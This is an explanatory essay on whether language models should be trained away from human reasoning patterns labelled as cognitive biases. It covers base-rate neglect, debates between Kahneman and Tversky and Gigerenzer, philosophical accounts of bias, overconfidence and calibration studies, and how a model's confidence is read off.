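# Should AI systems be trained away from human reasoning patterns labelled as biases?

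## What makes a pattern of reasoning a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a standard such as logic, probability theory or accuracy. Since the 1970s, psychologists have catalogued many such patterns, including overconfidence, anchoring on an arbitrary number and neglecting background statistics. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote and often give the same answers people do. Researchers therefore test models for human biases, and developers can train a model until it no longer shows a particular bias. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that several of these patterns are not errors. If they are right, some of this training would make models reason worse.

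Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, gave 240 reasoning items to six language models of an earlier generation, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2. One item, typical of such tests, describes a study of 1,000 people, of whom 995 are farmers and 5 are doctors. One participant wears a stethoscope, knows a great deal of medical vocabulary and is described as "an expert in medicine". The model has to say whether this person is more likely a doctor or a farmer. Most people would probably say a doctor. But the item tests for neglect of base rates (how common each group is to begin with), and the answer marked correct appears to be the farmer. A model that answers "doctor" loses the point, and its developer has to decide whether to train it to answer differently.

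### Credence, coherence and accuracy

Whether "doctor" is a mistake depends on numbers that the item leaves out. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone who knows only the two totals should have a credence of 0.5% that a person picked at random is a doctor. Bayesian updating is the rule for changing that figure when evidence comes in. The new credence is the probability of the claim given the evidence:

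P(doctor | description) = P(description | doctor) × P(doctor) / P(description)

Suppose that nine in ten doctors and one in a thousand farmers fit the description. Among the 1,000 people, we would then expect about 4.5 of the 5 doctors and one of the 995 farmers to fit it, so the credence in "doctor" rises from 0.5% to roughly 82%. If one in a hundred farmers fits, we would expect about ten farmers, and the credence rises only to 31%. The two answers are equally likely if about one in 220 farmers fits. It is hard to believe that so many farmers carry a stethoscope and have a reputation for medicine, so "doctor" looks like the better answer even after fully accounting for the base rate.

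Another item in the same test leaves no such room. In it, depression is three times as common among single people as among married people, and the age group is 80% married and 20% single. The task is to work out what share of depressed people in that group are single. Considering only the threefold difference gives 75%, but weighting by group size gives (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or 43%. The question supplies every number needed, so 75% is wrong.

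Bayes' rule is a norm of coherence, which concerns how credences fit together. Accuracy is how close they are to the truth, and incoherent credences can be more accurate than coherent ones. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and no rain 90%, while another gives rain 90% and no rain 20%. The second forecaster's credences are incoherent because they don't add up to 100%, but if it rains, they are much closer to the truth. Even so, coherent credences of 85% and 15% would have given the second forecaster a slightly smaller average squared error whether it rained or not.

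### How errors became the subject

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work gave the field its list of biases, began by studying errors to learn how people make judgments. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people judge probabilities and quantities using a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which usually serve them well but sometimes lead to severe, systematic mistakes. They compared these shortcuts to judging distance by sharpness. Distant things do look blurrier, but in poor visibility people overestimate how far away everything is. Each shortcut produces its own pattern of errors, so the pattern was evidence of which shortcut people were using.

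Their study of base rates is the best example of the method. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times higher with 70 engineers than with 30. This holds however strongly the sketch suggests an engineer, because comparing the two sets of subjects cancels that out. (The farmer item has no such safeguard.) Yet both sets of subjects gave essentially the same probabilities. Both answered 50% even for a sketch of a capable, well-liked married man of 30, which carried no information about his profession. Subjects who saw no sketch correctly answered 70% and 30%.

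Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype, with little or no regard for the base rate. They later softened this claim in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996), where they wrote that base rates had a small but statistically significant effect in the original experiment. They read the later studies as showing that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them.

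The philosopher David Thorstad recounts in *Cognitive bias in large language models* how researchers increasingly studied biases separately from the mental shortcuts that produced them, as departures from what a rational agent would believe or choose. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the focus on errors, once only a method, had become "a significant part of the message". In this usage, calling a pattern of reasoning a bias is a criticism, and it holds only if the norm the pattern departs from is the right one for the problem.

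### The defence of human reasoning

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticised the norms Kahneman and Tversky used to grade people's answers. He complained that they would choose a convenient rule of probability, add some real-world content afterwards, and then disregard that content when grading. A practising statistician starts with the content of the problem and builds a model from it. One of his examples concerns the rule that a person cannot be more likely to die within a week than within a year, since every death within the week is also a death within the year. If the question is about a patient already on the verge of dying, a sensible listener will take it to mean next week as against the rest of the year, and will answer "within a week". That answer breaks the rule, but it is based on quite a good reading of what the questioner wanted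 to know.

Gigerenzer also raised a more radical objection, based on some statisticians' view that probability is a long-run frequency and does not apply to single events, such as whether a particular person is an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky replied that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involved probabilities of that sort. For the others they had used norms that were "eclectic and often objective", including measured quantities that people got wrong. Gigerenzer counted five of thirteen. On either count, this objection does not apply to most of the biases, but that does not answer the complaint about ignoring content.

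The two sides also disagreed about the experimental evidence. Gigerenzer reported that when people received statistical information as counts of cases instead of percentages, the share of their judgments that agreed with Bayes' rule about tripled. He took this to mean that human reasoning is suited to information in the form people get it from experience. Kahneman and Tversky pointed to an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which subjects learned from experience, diagnosing 250 patients one after another with immediate feedback. One disease was three times as common as the other, but subjects afterwards estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease as if the two were equally common. The format therefore matters a good deal, but a better one does not reliably remove the error.

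Gigerenzer's own position, ecological rationality, is that a shortcut is good or bad relative to the environment in which people use it. When behaviour departs from a theory of rational choice, the theory may be at fault, and Gigerenzer (2018) argues that behavioural economists gave this possibility too little consideration.

In Herbert Simon's older idea of bounded rationality, people depart from the norms because their memory, attention and time are limited. Its modern descendant, resource rationality, concerns the best use of limited time, memory and computation, even where some error remains. This is a more modest defence than Gigerenzer's, because it justifies only the decision not to put more effort into getting the answer right, not the wrong answer itself.

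Philosophers have since taken up both lines of argument. Thorstad includes Kevin Dorst's work on polarization, Thomas Icard's work on resource rationality and his own work in a programme he calls "vindicatory epistemology". Its members offer rational defences of patterns labelled as biases, arguing that a rational reasoner would show the same pattern in that situation. They support these defences by re-examining the experiments and by arguing about the norm.

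An ingenious defender can make almost any wrong answer seem reasonable by proposing a different reading of the question, a background assumption or a shortage of time. Kahneman remarked in 1981 that his critics recognised only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West called this attitude Panglossian, after Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds. A defence of an answer as rational deserves belief when it also makes a prediction that could prove false, for instance that answers will change once the experimenter rewords an ambiguous question or allows more time.

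In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a blog post about an early version of his paper, Thorstad (2024) answers the charge by naming a bias he thinks is real, the framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described to subjects a disease likely to kill 600 people and two programmes for fighting it. Some subjects read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die under each. The programmes were the same in both versions, but the one most subjects preferred changed with the description. Talboy and Fuller (2023) found the same pattern in language models, and Thorstad accepts that it is undesirable.

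Thorstad's concession about framing is well chosen, because the norm involved requires only that the same options get the same ranking. Even so, the revised version of his paper lists José Bermúdez's book *Frame It Again* among works that challenge the norms behind alleged biases, and it includes framing among the allegations that still need assessment. Thorstad has shown that a defender of human reasoning can admit to a real bias, but he has not given a general rule for telling which biases are real.

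### What the word can mean

Part of the dispute is about what "bias" means. In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a norm-theoretic account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A referee who consistently favours the home side, for example, departs from the norm of impartiality. Johnson (2024) observes in *Varieties of Bias* that this account explains why people disagree so often about who is biased. They hold different views about which norms are genuine, as Gigerenzer and Kahneman do.

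A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two problem cases for Kelly's account. In the first, someone who always makes the same slip in logic departs systematically from a norm, but most people would call this person mistaken rather than biased. Kelly accepts some distance from everyday usage in such cases because he is refining the concept for theoretical use. The second case is a more serious problem. People once believed, on the evidence they had, that the sun goes around the earth. They were wrong but not biased, because they had fitted their beliefs to their evidence. The reviewer concludes that truth is the aim of belief, while the norm is to follow the evidence. On that view, a record of wrong answers does not by itself show that someone is irrational.

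Evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion. On Gabbrielle Johnson's functional account, a bias is whatever systematically moves a system towards one of them, whether or not that is a bad thing. For example, the human visual system has a built-in assumption that light comes from above, which is usually true outdoors but also makes people see a shaded circle on a flat page as a bump. Computer scientists use "inductive bias" in much the same sense. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning algorithm without any such bias could not generalise beyond its examples.

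Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* that this description fits many textbook cases of bias poorly. For example, a judge who convicts against decisive evidence is not filling a gap in the evidence. Kelly also allows a sense of the word that implies no criticism, as in "a biased coin". Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this second sense.

Statisticians have long had a neutral sense of their own. For them the bias of an estimator is the gap between its average estimate and the true value, and it is one ingredient of error among others:

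expected squared error = bias² + variance

An unbiased method whose estimates have a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 9. A method that is off by 1 on average but has a variance of only 4 has an expected squared error of 5. (If the quantity being predicted is itself noisy, that noise adds to both errors.) With little data, the biased method is often more accurate, a point Gigerenzer has emphasised. Removing every bias in Johnson's sense would leave a model unable to learn, and removing every bias in the statistician's sense might well make it less accurate. It is sensible to train away only bias in the critical sense, and identifying that kind of bias requires a norm that someone can defend.

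### Whose norms apply to a language model

Researchers who look for cognitive biases in language models generally use "bias" as a criticism. That criticism may not apply, because on many views a language model lacks the consciousness, unified agency or understanding that would make it subject to norms of reasoning. Thorstad's paper avoids this difficulty with what he calls a surrogate account, on which a cognitive bias in a model is whatever would be a cognitive bias in a human. If a person is biased when they choose a different programme because the same outcomes are described as lives lost rather than lives saved, then so is a model that does the same. Readers who believe that models merely simulate reasoning can apply the account to the outputs alone.

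On this account, defences of human reasoning apply to models as well as criticisms do. If a pattern of reasoning can be defended as rational in people, the same defence should apply to a model that gives the same answers in the same circumstances. Thorstad argues along these lines about a card puzzle in logic, the classification of drug interactions and the writing of computer code.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the same norms apply to people and models. Thorstad responds that anyone who thinks the norms are radically different should stop looking for human biases in models, because finding one would prove nothing. That is a fair answer to those who accuse models of bias, but it does not help developers, who still have to choose what to reward. How far the assumption holds seems to depend on the kind of defence. In the stethoscope example, the calculation is the same for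 a person and a model, provided both have the same information about farmers and doctors. A defence based on limited time or resources applies less well to models. Someone with ten seconds to spare may be right to settle for a rough guess, but that does not justify a rough guess from a model that could easily run a longer calculation.

Developers face these problems when they write a debiasing objective, a training target that rewards a model for no longer showing a given bias. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) took two techniques for reducing bias in human crowd workers and tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, across six biases. *CogBias* (2026) covers both measurement and mitigation. A debiasing objective needs a right answer to reward. A model rewarded for answering 43% on the depression item practises weighing a base rate against other evidence,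 but a model rewarded for answering "farmer" may learn to discount strong evidence whenever the base rate is low. In a clinic, that could mean dismissing a telling symptom because the disease is rare.

A doubtful norm does less harm in an evaluation than in training, at least until someone acts on the score. Thorstad warns against judging a model by any single bias, since accuracy, speed and robustness also matter, and greater accuracy sometimes means less coherence. Laboratory items also show only that a model can exhibit a bias. A buyer would want to know how often it does so in the work people give it, which has to be measured separately.

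The dispute is hardest to avoid in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because much of it relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. Raters reason like other people, and Johnson describes how machine-learning systems pick up biases from their training data. If a rater prefers an answer because of a plain error, such as the 75% on depression, the developer has good reason to correct for it. But if the preference comes from something the rater knows and the answer key omits, such as how few farmers own a stethoscope, correcting for it discards knowledge the developer hired the rater to provide.

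## Overconfidence on quiz questions

The usual test for overconfidence is a quiz in which people answer questions and rate how sure they are of each answer. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, gave such a quiz to 200 people in the United States. He formed every possible pair from the country's 20 most populous cities, 190 pairs in all, and showed each person 20 of them at random. People picked the city they thought had more inhabitants and stated their confidence on a scale from 50%, for a pure guess, to 100%. One pair was Denver and Phoenix, another San Jose and Seattle. (Phoenix and San Jose are larger.)

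Over the whole quiz, average confidence was 79.8%, but only 68.0% of the answers were right. Dorst then split the questions by how many people had answered them correctly. On the hard questions, where fewer than 75% of answers were right, average confidence was 75.1% and accuracy was 45.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the easy questions, people were underconfident, with average confidence of 84.7% and accuracy of 92.1%.

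Psychologists have found gaps like the one on the hard questions many times, and Kahneman once said overconfidence was the bias he would remove if he had a magic wand. Dorst points out that calling such a gap overconfidence confuses a measurement of people's answers with a judgement about their rationality. The people who took his quiz were over-calibrated, meaning that they were right less often than their confidence implied. They were overconfident only if they were more confident than their evidence made it rational to be. A pupil who learned her geography from an outdated textbook could be over-calibrated without being overconfident, because the book gave her good reason to be confident.

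### From wrong answers to irrational ones

To see what connects the fact to the verdict, take all the answers in which one person, whom Dorst names Calvin, is 80% confident. Three quantities matter:

- C, his actual credence, here 80%
- R, the average credence that his evidence makes it rational to have in those answers
- T, the proportion of those answers that are true

Calvin is over-calibrated if T is well below C, and overconfident if R is well below C. Experimenters can measure C and T but can't measure R directly, so they use T as a proxy for R. Dorst calls the step from "T is below C" to "R is below C" the right-and-rational inference, and he knows of no earlier study that investigated R itself.

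The inference is often a good one. Before marking the quiz, the experimenter knows less about Calvin's answers than Calvin does, and so should defer to whatever credence Calvin's evidence supports:

P(an answer is right | R = x) = x

An experimenter who defers in this way expects about 80% of the answers to be right if Calvin is rational and fewer if he is overconfident, so finding fewer is evidence of overconfidence. Suppose Calvin gives 50 such answers and R is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. There is initially a 37.5% chance that R is below 75%, which would make him substantially overconfident. If only 35 of the 50 answers are right, that chance rises to 78%.

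The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that once R is fixed, one wrong answer does not make another more likely. Dorst shows what happens without it by imagining an urn of misprinted coins, 60 with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. It is rational to be 60% confident that any given toss will land heads, but all ten will land the same way. If the coin has two heads, 100% of the claims held with 60% confidence will be true, and if it has two tails, none will. A perfectly rational person is therefore certain to be miscalibrated and knows it beforehand. The errors would cancel over many draws, since 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%, but all ten tosses come from a single draw.

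A quiz on a single subject can resemble the urn. Someone who judges a city's size by its fame may wrongly answer that Seattle is larger than San Jose, since Seattle is probably more famous, and may get other pairs wrong for the same reason.

Deference fails when the experimenter knows something about the answers that Calvin did not. For example, Calvin was at least 50% confident in each answer he got wrong, so he is over-calibrated on the set of those questions, as anyone who isn't omniscient would be. Selecting the questions that most people got wrong has a similar but milder effect, and Dorst got the figures of 75% and 45% this way. Deference also fails when the experimenter learns that a whole quiz went badly. Suppose this news lowers the chance that an answer is right by ten percentage points, whatever Calvin's evidence supported. Then we would expect a rational Calvin to get 35 out of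 50 right. The chance that he is substantially overconfident falls from 37.5% to 22%, and the chance that R lies between 75% and 85% rises from 27.5% to 61%.

This argument depends on the claim that a low score is not itself a sign of irrationality. Dorst argues that the score depends on which city Calvin picks, while overconfidence concerns how sure he is of his choice. An overconfident person and a rational one with the same evidence would mostly pick the same cities. That seems right for city populations, where few people have much evidence to misuse. It is less likely to hold for questions that people get wrong by ignoring evidence they have.

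### The hard-easy effect

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention in 1977 to the same pattern that Dorst later found. People's confidence tends to exceed their accuracy on question sets where they get fewer than about 75% of answers right, and to fall below it on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and many have taken it to show that people fail to adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the task.

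Dorst asked how large the hard-easy effect would be in someone who made no mistakes in reasoning. He simulated an expert, Bianca, who can read the bias of a coin from its markings. Each coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be any value between 50% and 100%, and Bianca's confidence in heads is exactly that probability. Across all the quizzes, she is perfectly calibrated. But on quizzes where only 60% of the coins land heads, her average confidence is 72.7%, and on quizzes where 90% do, it is 77%. She is overconfident on the hard quizzes and underconfident on the easy ones, although she is as rational as anyone could be.

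This happens because a bad score is due partly to difficult coins and partly to bad luck, and Bianca can see only the coins. Luck matters far more in this set-up, since the variance of the outcome of a toss is 3/16, nine times the variance of a coin's bias, which is 1/48. On average, then, only about a ninth of any shortfall in the score comes from the coins. When the score is 15 points below the usual 75%, we should expect her confidence to be less than two points lower, which is roughly what the simulation gave. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) derived the mathematical conditions for the effect and concluded that judges of every type show it in almost all cases. We therefore learn little about how well someone reasons from the fact that they show it.

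Its size might be more informative, so Dorst compared the simulations with his 200 quiz-takers. The flawless Bianca's accuracy rose more steeply with her confidence than theirs did, so on this model people fell well short of perfect rationality, although by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest. Dorst then added random noise to her stated confidence, and her results fit theirs closely when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. That is a lot on a scale only 0.5 wide, enough to carry a credence of 75% past one end or the other about 40% of the time. People who behaved like this would be rational on average but often far from rational on any one question.

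Even the noisy version did not account well for how badly people did on the hard questions. Of 8 million simulated quizzes, only 183 had a score of 51.5% or lower, whereas the real score was 45.2%. Dorst concluded that the answers were probably not independent. In a revised simulation, he gave each quiz its own random degree of misleadingness, which shifted the chances of all its coins together, much as in the urn. Extreme scores then became far more likely, and the simulation fitted the human answers with half as much noise. He had built this model before the experiment but thought of applying it only after seeing the results, so he warns readers to discount the comparison.

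The revised model shows only that fairly rational people could have given these answers, since a model of people who overrate their knowledge might fit just as well. Quizzes on other topics could help distinguish the two explanations. If some topics mislead people by chance, others should make them too cautious, and the gap between confidence and accuracy should average out to about zero over many topics. The average confidence should remain higher than the average accuracy if people generally overrate their knowledge.

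### Representative questions and random error

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people answer quiz questions using cues whose reliability they have learned from experience. One cue for the size of a West German city was whether it had a football team in the top division. When only one city in a pair had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this cue with 91% confidence will be well calibrated if such pairs are drawn at random, but overconfident if the person setting the quiz prefers pairs where the cue fails. People who set quizzes like surprising answers, so they ask questions such as "Is New York or Rome farther north?", which most people get wrong.

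To test this, Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions and 300 pairs drawn from a random sample of large West German cities. On the general-knowledge questions the students were 66.7% confident and 52.9% right. On the city pairs they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% right. When the researchers picked out 50 city pairs as difficult as the general-knowledge questions, the students were overconfident on those too. In a second experiment, 97 students were overconfident on random city pairs by about two to four percentage points.

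Critics, notably Griffin and Tversky, replied that the random pairs were easier, so this was the hard-easy effect again. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, addressed this objection by reviewing 130 sets of results from two-option quizzes. In 35 of them, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined domain. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or gave no details.

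| Question set | Average confidence | Answers right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Juslin and colleagues, 95 selected sets | 73% | 64% | +9 |
| Juslin and colleagues, 35 representative sets | 73% | 72% | +1 |
| Dorst, all questions | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 |
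| Dorst, hard questions only | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 |
| Dorst, easy questions only | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 |

In the review, people were equally confident on selected and representative sets of questions, but their accuracy differed. Difficulty did not fully explain the difference in overconfidence. Among sets where 65% of answers were right, confidence exceeded accuracy by ten points for selected questions and five for representative ones. Across the 35 representative sets, the average gap was one point, which is what we would expect if some topics happen to make people overconfident and others underconfident. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to overrate one's knowledge, at least on quizzes of this kind.

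Dorst's quiz doesn't fit this pattern well. He too drew his pairs at random from a defined domain, yet a 12-point gap remained. The topic may have been an unlucky choice. Kahneman and Tversky had also objected that it is rarely clear what a representative set of questions would be, and Dorst's domain, the 20 largest American cities, was a convenient choice but not an obvious one.

Another explanation is random error. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that it can make people appear either overconfident or underconfident through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. If people's stated confidence contains random error, some answers will be marked 100% only because the error was upward, so fewer than 100% of the answers marked that way will be right. The limits of the scale add to this effect, because error can only lower a rating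 that would otherwise be 100% and only raise one that would otherwise be 50%.

Juslin and colleagues identified another problem with the usual measure of overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the proportion of right answers. A chance dip in right answers makes a quiz look harder and also makes its takers look more overconfident. The remedy is to use half the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. In data from their own laboratory, a quiz with a score ten points lower originally showed about six points more overconfidence. After corrections for the ends of the scale and for this shared error, the difference was two points, which was not statistically significant. They add that each correction rests on its own assumptions, and that combining them calls for caution.

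Random error in how people state their confidence is a weaker defence than an unlucky subject. It can make people look overconfident even if they have no tendency towards high confidence, but it does not make the erroneous answers rational. A person who says 100% by mistake and is right 90% of the time has still told the listener something false.

Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare American states by voting rate and by level of education. About half the answers were right, and people were overconfident. Juslin and colleagues discount such results because the confidence scale starts at 50%, so when half the answers are right, any error in confidence counts as overconfidence. The critics can fairly reply that someone who can do no better than a coin toss on a subject should say 50%, and these people gave higher figures.

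### Ranking oneself against other people

In a well-known survey by Ola Svenson, 77% of Swedish subjects considered themselves safer drivers than the median. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, showed that a population of rational Bayesian updaters could give answers like these.

Their example in an earlier version, Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, has three equally common types of driver. In a given period, a low-skilled driver has an 80% chance of causing an accident, a medium-skilled driver 40% and a high-skilled driver none. Nobody knows their own type at the start. After one period, 60% of drivers have caused no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them should have these credences:

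P(high | no accident) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

P(medium | no accident) = 1/3, and P(low | no accident) = 1/9

So 60% of drivers rationally believe they are more likely than not to be in the top third. The other 40%, who caused an accident, assign a probability of 2/3 to being low-skilled and 1/3 to being medium-skilled. Averaged over all drivers, the probability assigned to each skill level is 1/3, as it should be. The survey result looks absurd only because the answer "better than average" doesn't show how unsure people are.

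There is a limit to what this can excuse. In a rational population, people's credences that they belong to the top 30% must average 30%. If everyone who claims to be in that group has a credence of at least 50%, no more than 60% of people can make the claim. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, state the general rule. When a fraction x of people have a credence of at least q that they are in the top y, with y smaller than q, a rational population requires:

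q × x ≤ y

Among Svenson's American subjects, 82.5% placed themselves in the top 30% for driving skill. That exceeds the limit if they meant they were at least 50% confident of ranking there.

Because nobody can be sure what survey answers mean, the three researchers ran experiments in which people bet on their own performance. In one, 129 people chose between a bet that paid $10 if they scored in the top 30% on a quiz and a draw with a 50% chance of paying $10. Choosing the quiz bet implies that a person sees about a 50% chance or better of scoring in the top 30%. Both experiments found more confidence than a rational population that understood the quizzes well could have, although not on every measure. The quizzes were easy, which is known to raise people's self-rankings, and the researchers had advertised the first study in terms likely to attract confident people. Even so, the two economists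 who had shown that better-than-average surveys don't prove overconfidence both found it with a better test.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, report that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks they underestimate how well they did but think they did better than others. A plausible reason is that people know a little about their own performance and less about anyone else's. Suppose someone expects scores of about 7 out of 10, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets 3. They may guess 4 for themselves and 6 for other people. They would then be overestimating their own score while ranking themselves below average, whereas vanity alone would lead them to overestimate both their score and their rank.

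Experience may not remove such errors, even in a rational learner. Lemoine (2018) models people who put in more effort when they are more confident. If they believe effort reliably improves results, they unlearn overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident.

### Asking for a range

Interval tests give the critics better evidence than two-option quizzes do. The experimenter asks for a range, such as the narrowest one that a person is 90% confident contains the population of the United Kingdom. Nine in ten such ranges should contain the true value, but Dorst and the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern say that usually only 40% to 60% do. Researchers almost never find ranges that are too wide.

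Measured overconfidence depends on how the question is asked. In one experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern describe, people gave 80% confidence intervals in two ways. When they named a range directly, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they named the lower and upper limits separately, with a confidence level for each, the resulting range contained it 57% of the time. Both are ways of requesting the same interval, so simple overconfidence should have affected them equally.

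Dorst and Mandelkern think people treat a request for a range as an ordinary question and answer with a guess. A good guess has to be both likely to be true and informative. If the possible populations are split into ten bands of ten million, up to 100 million, then "60 to 80 million" rules out eight of the ten and "50 to 100 million" rules out only five, so the narrower range is more informative. People have no such reason to narrow their answer when asked only for the lower limit, because "50 million" is as specific as "60 million". The same habit works well in conversation, where a host who asks when a guest will arrive has little use for "between 5 and 8".

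Their account also explains some odd findings. In one study, people's 99% intervals were no wider than their 75% intervals. In another, people who had given ten 90% intervals estimated that about six were correct, so they did not have 90% confidence in them.

The account does not explain all of the overconfidence. In the 80% experiment, people who named a range directly fell 41 points short of calibration. Changing the method, which removed any reward for a narrow answer, reduced the shortfall by 18 points, leaving 23. Juslin and colleagues explain the gap between methods differently, attributing most of it to random error in judgement and a modest part to people staying too close to their first guess.

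In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst suggests that rational people could miss this often on a hard quiz. Someone who gives a 90% interval is 95% confident that the truth is above the lower limit and 95% confident that it is below the upper one. In his simulations, at most 75% of claims held with that much confidence are true on hard quizzes. If each limit is wrong a quarter of the time, the interval misses half the time. But if this were the main reason people miss so often, their intervals should be too wide on some easy quizzes, and researchers have found hardly any quizzes like that.

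A reader of the essay on intervals objected that someone who understands what a 90% interval is, and who stands to gain from being calibrated, should simply widen the range. Dorst answered that most experiments offer no such gain and that it is hard to design one. If experimenters paid people for getting nine of ten ranges correct, the best strategy would be to give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to be wrong. But statisticians have a scoring rule that avoids this problem. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. People minimize their expected penalty by choosing a lower limit they are 95% sure the truth is above and an upper limit they are 95% sure it is below. An experiment that paid people by this rule would show how much of the narrowness is a conversational habit that they can drop.

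### Where the critics are on firmer ground

Kahneman and Tversky argued that calibration matters for communication. If a surgeon says she is 99% confident of a complete recovery, her patient would be upset to learn that she is right only 75% of the time when she says this. It makes little difference to the patient whether the surgeon reasoned badly, had misleading evidence or used the scale carelessly. Kahneman and Tversky also cited overconfidence in recession forecasts, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where nobody has selected the questions for being tricky.

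Some evidence against human confidence doesn't depend on which answers were right. A coherent person's average confidence must equal the proportion of answers they expect to have right. After each block of 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked students how many they had answered correctly. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' average confidence implied about 33 right answers, but they estimated about 25, close to the true figure of 26 or 27. On the random city pairs, their confidence implied about 35 and they estimated about 27, when the true figure was 36. Bad luck or a tricky quiz cannot explain the gap between confidence and estimate, because both are the same person's judgements of the same answers.

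Gigerenzer and colleagues take the frequency view of probability, so they do not regard the mismatch between the students' confidence in single answers and their estimates of their scores as an error. For anyone who accepts credences in single claims, as Dorst does, the mismatch plainly violates probability theory. But it doesn't determine which judgement to correct, because the students' score estimates were nearly right on one set of questions and their confidence was nearly right on the other.

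Overconfidence can also cost money. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, had 410 people solve anagrams in a game of double or quits. Those who passed the first level could stop with €10 or try a harder one. Passing the second level was worth €14 and a chance to go on to €26, while failing left them with €4. Among the slowest third of solvers, 102 people passed the first level and about 55 of them (54%) went on, but only 5 (9%) passed the second. Even if passing it had guaranteed the €26 prize, they would have needed a 27% success rate to break even.

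These people had spent nine rounds finding out how fast they were. Some may still have enjoyed the risk, and a defender could say that the harder anagrams surprised everyone at once, as in the urn example. But across the whole experiment, people became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability.

Simple remedies for overconfidence tend to fail. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students about it and offered half a prize for good performance, but neither measure reduced it. The prize slightly increased confidence among students who had not been warned. Dorst, citing work on forecasting by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, still regards calibration scores as an excellent guide to how wrong someone has been and how to improve, but a flawed guide to whether they were irrational.

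### Dividing the effect

The defenders can explain most of the hard-easy effect and the fact that most people rank themselves above the median, because a perfect reasoner would show both. They can also explain part of the narrowness of people's ranges. The critics' evidence is the ranges that stay too narrow when people give one limit at a time, the mismatch between confidence and expected scores, and some of the bad bets. The 12-point gap on Dorst's city quiz, taken as a whole, doesn't yet support either side. Settling it would take similar quizzes on many subjects, chosen before anyone knew the scores.

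For a developer deciding whether to train a language model to be calibrated, whether its overconfidence is irrational matters less than the size of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Someone who acts on answers given with 90% confidence needs them to be right nine times in ten, even if the model was reasonable to trust the evidence that misled it. But the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. If the developer tested only questions that models tend to get wrong, even a perfect reasoner would appear overconfident, and training the model until that gap closed would leave it underconfident on all other questions.

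## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

Calibration is the easiest debiasing objective to define. A developer needs only a large set of questions with known answers and a number for how confident the model is in each answer it gives. The developer doesn't have to decide how a sensible person would read a question about doctors and farmers.

### Reading off a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in the four options. They can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true" as its confidence in that answer. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in a phrase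 such as "somewhat high".

These methods often disagree. A token probability measures how likely the model is to write an answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right. The difference is largest when the model reasons in writing first. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. Stated percentages avoid this problem, but they are coarse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers on one test.

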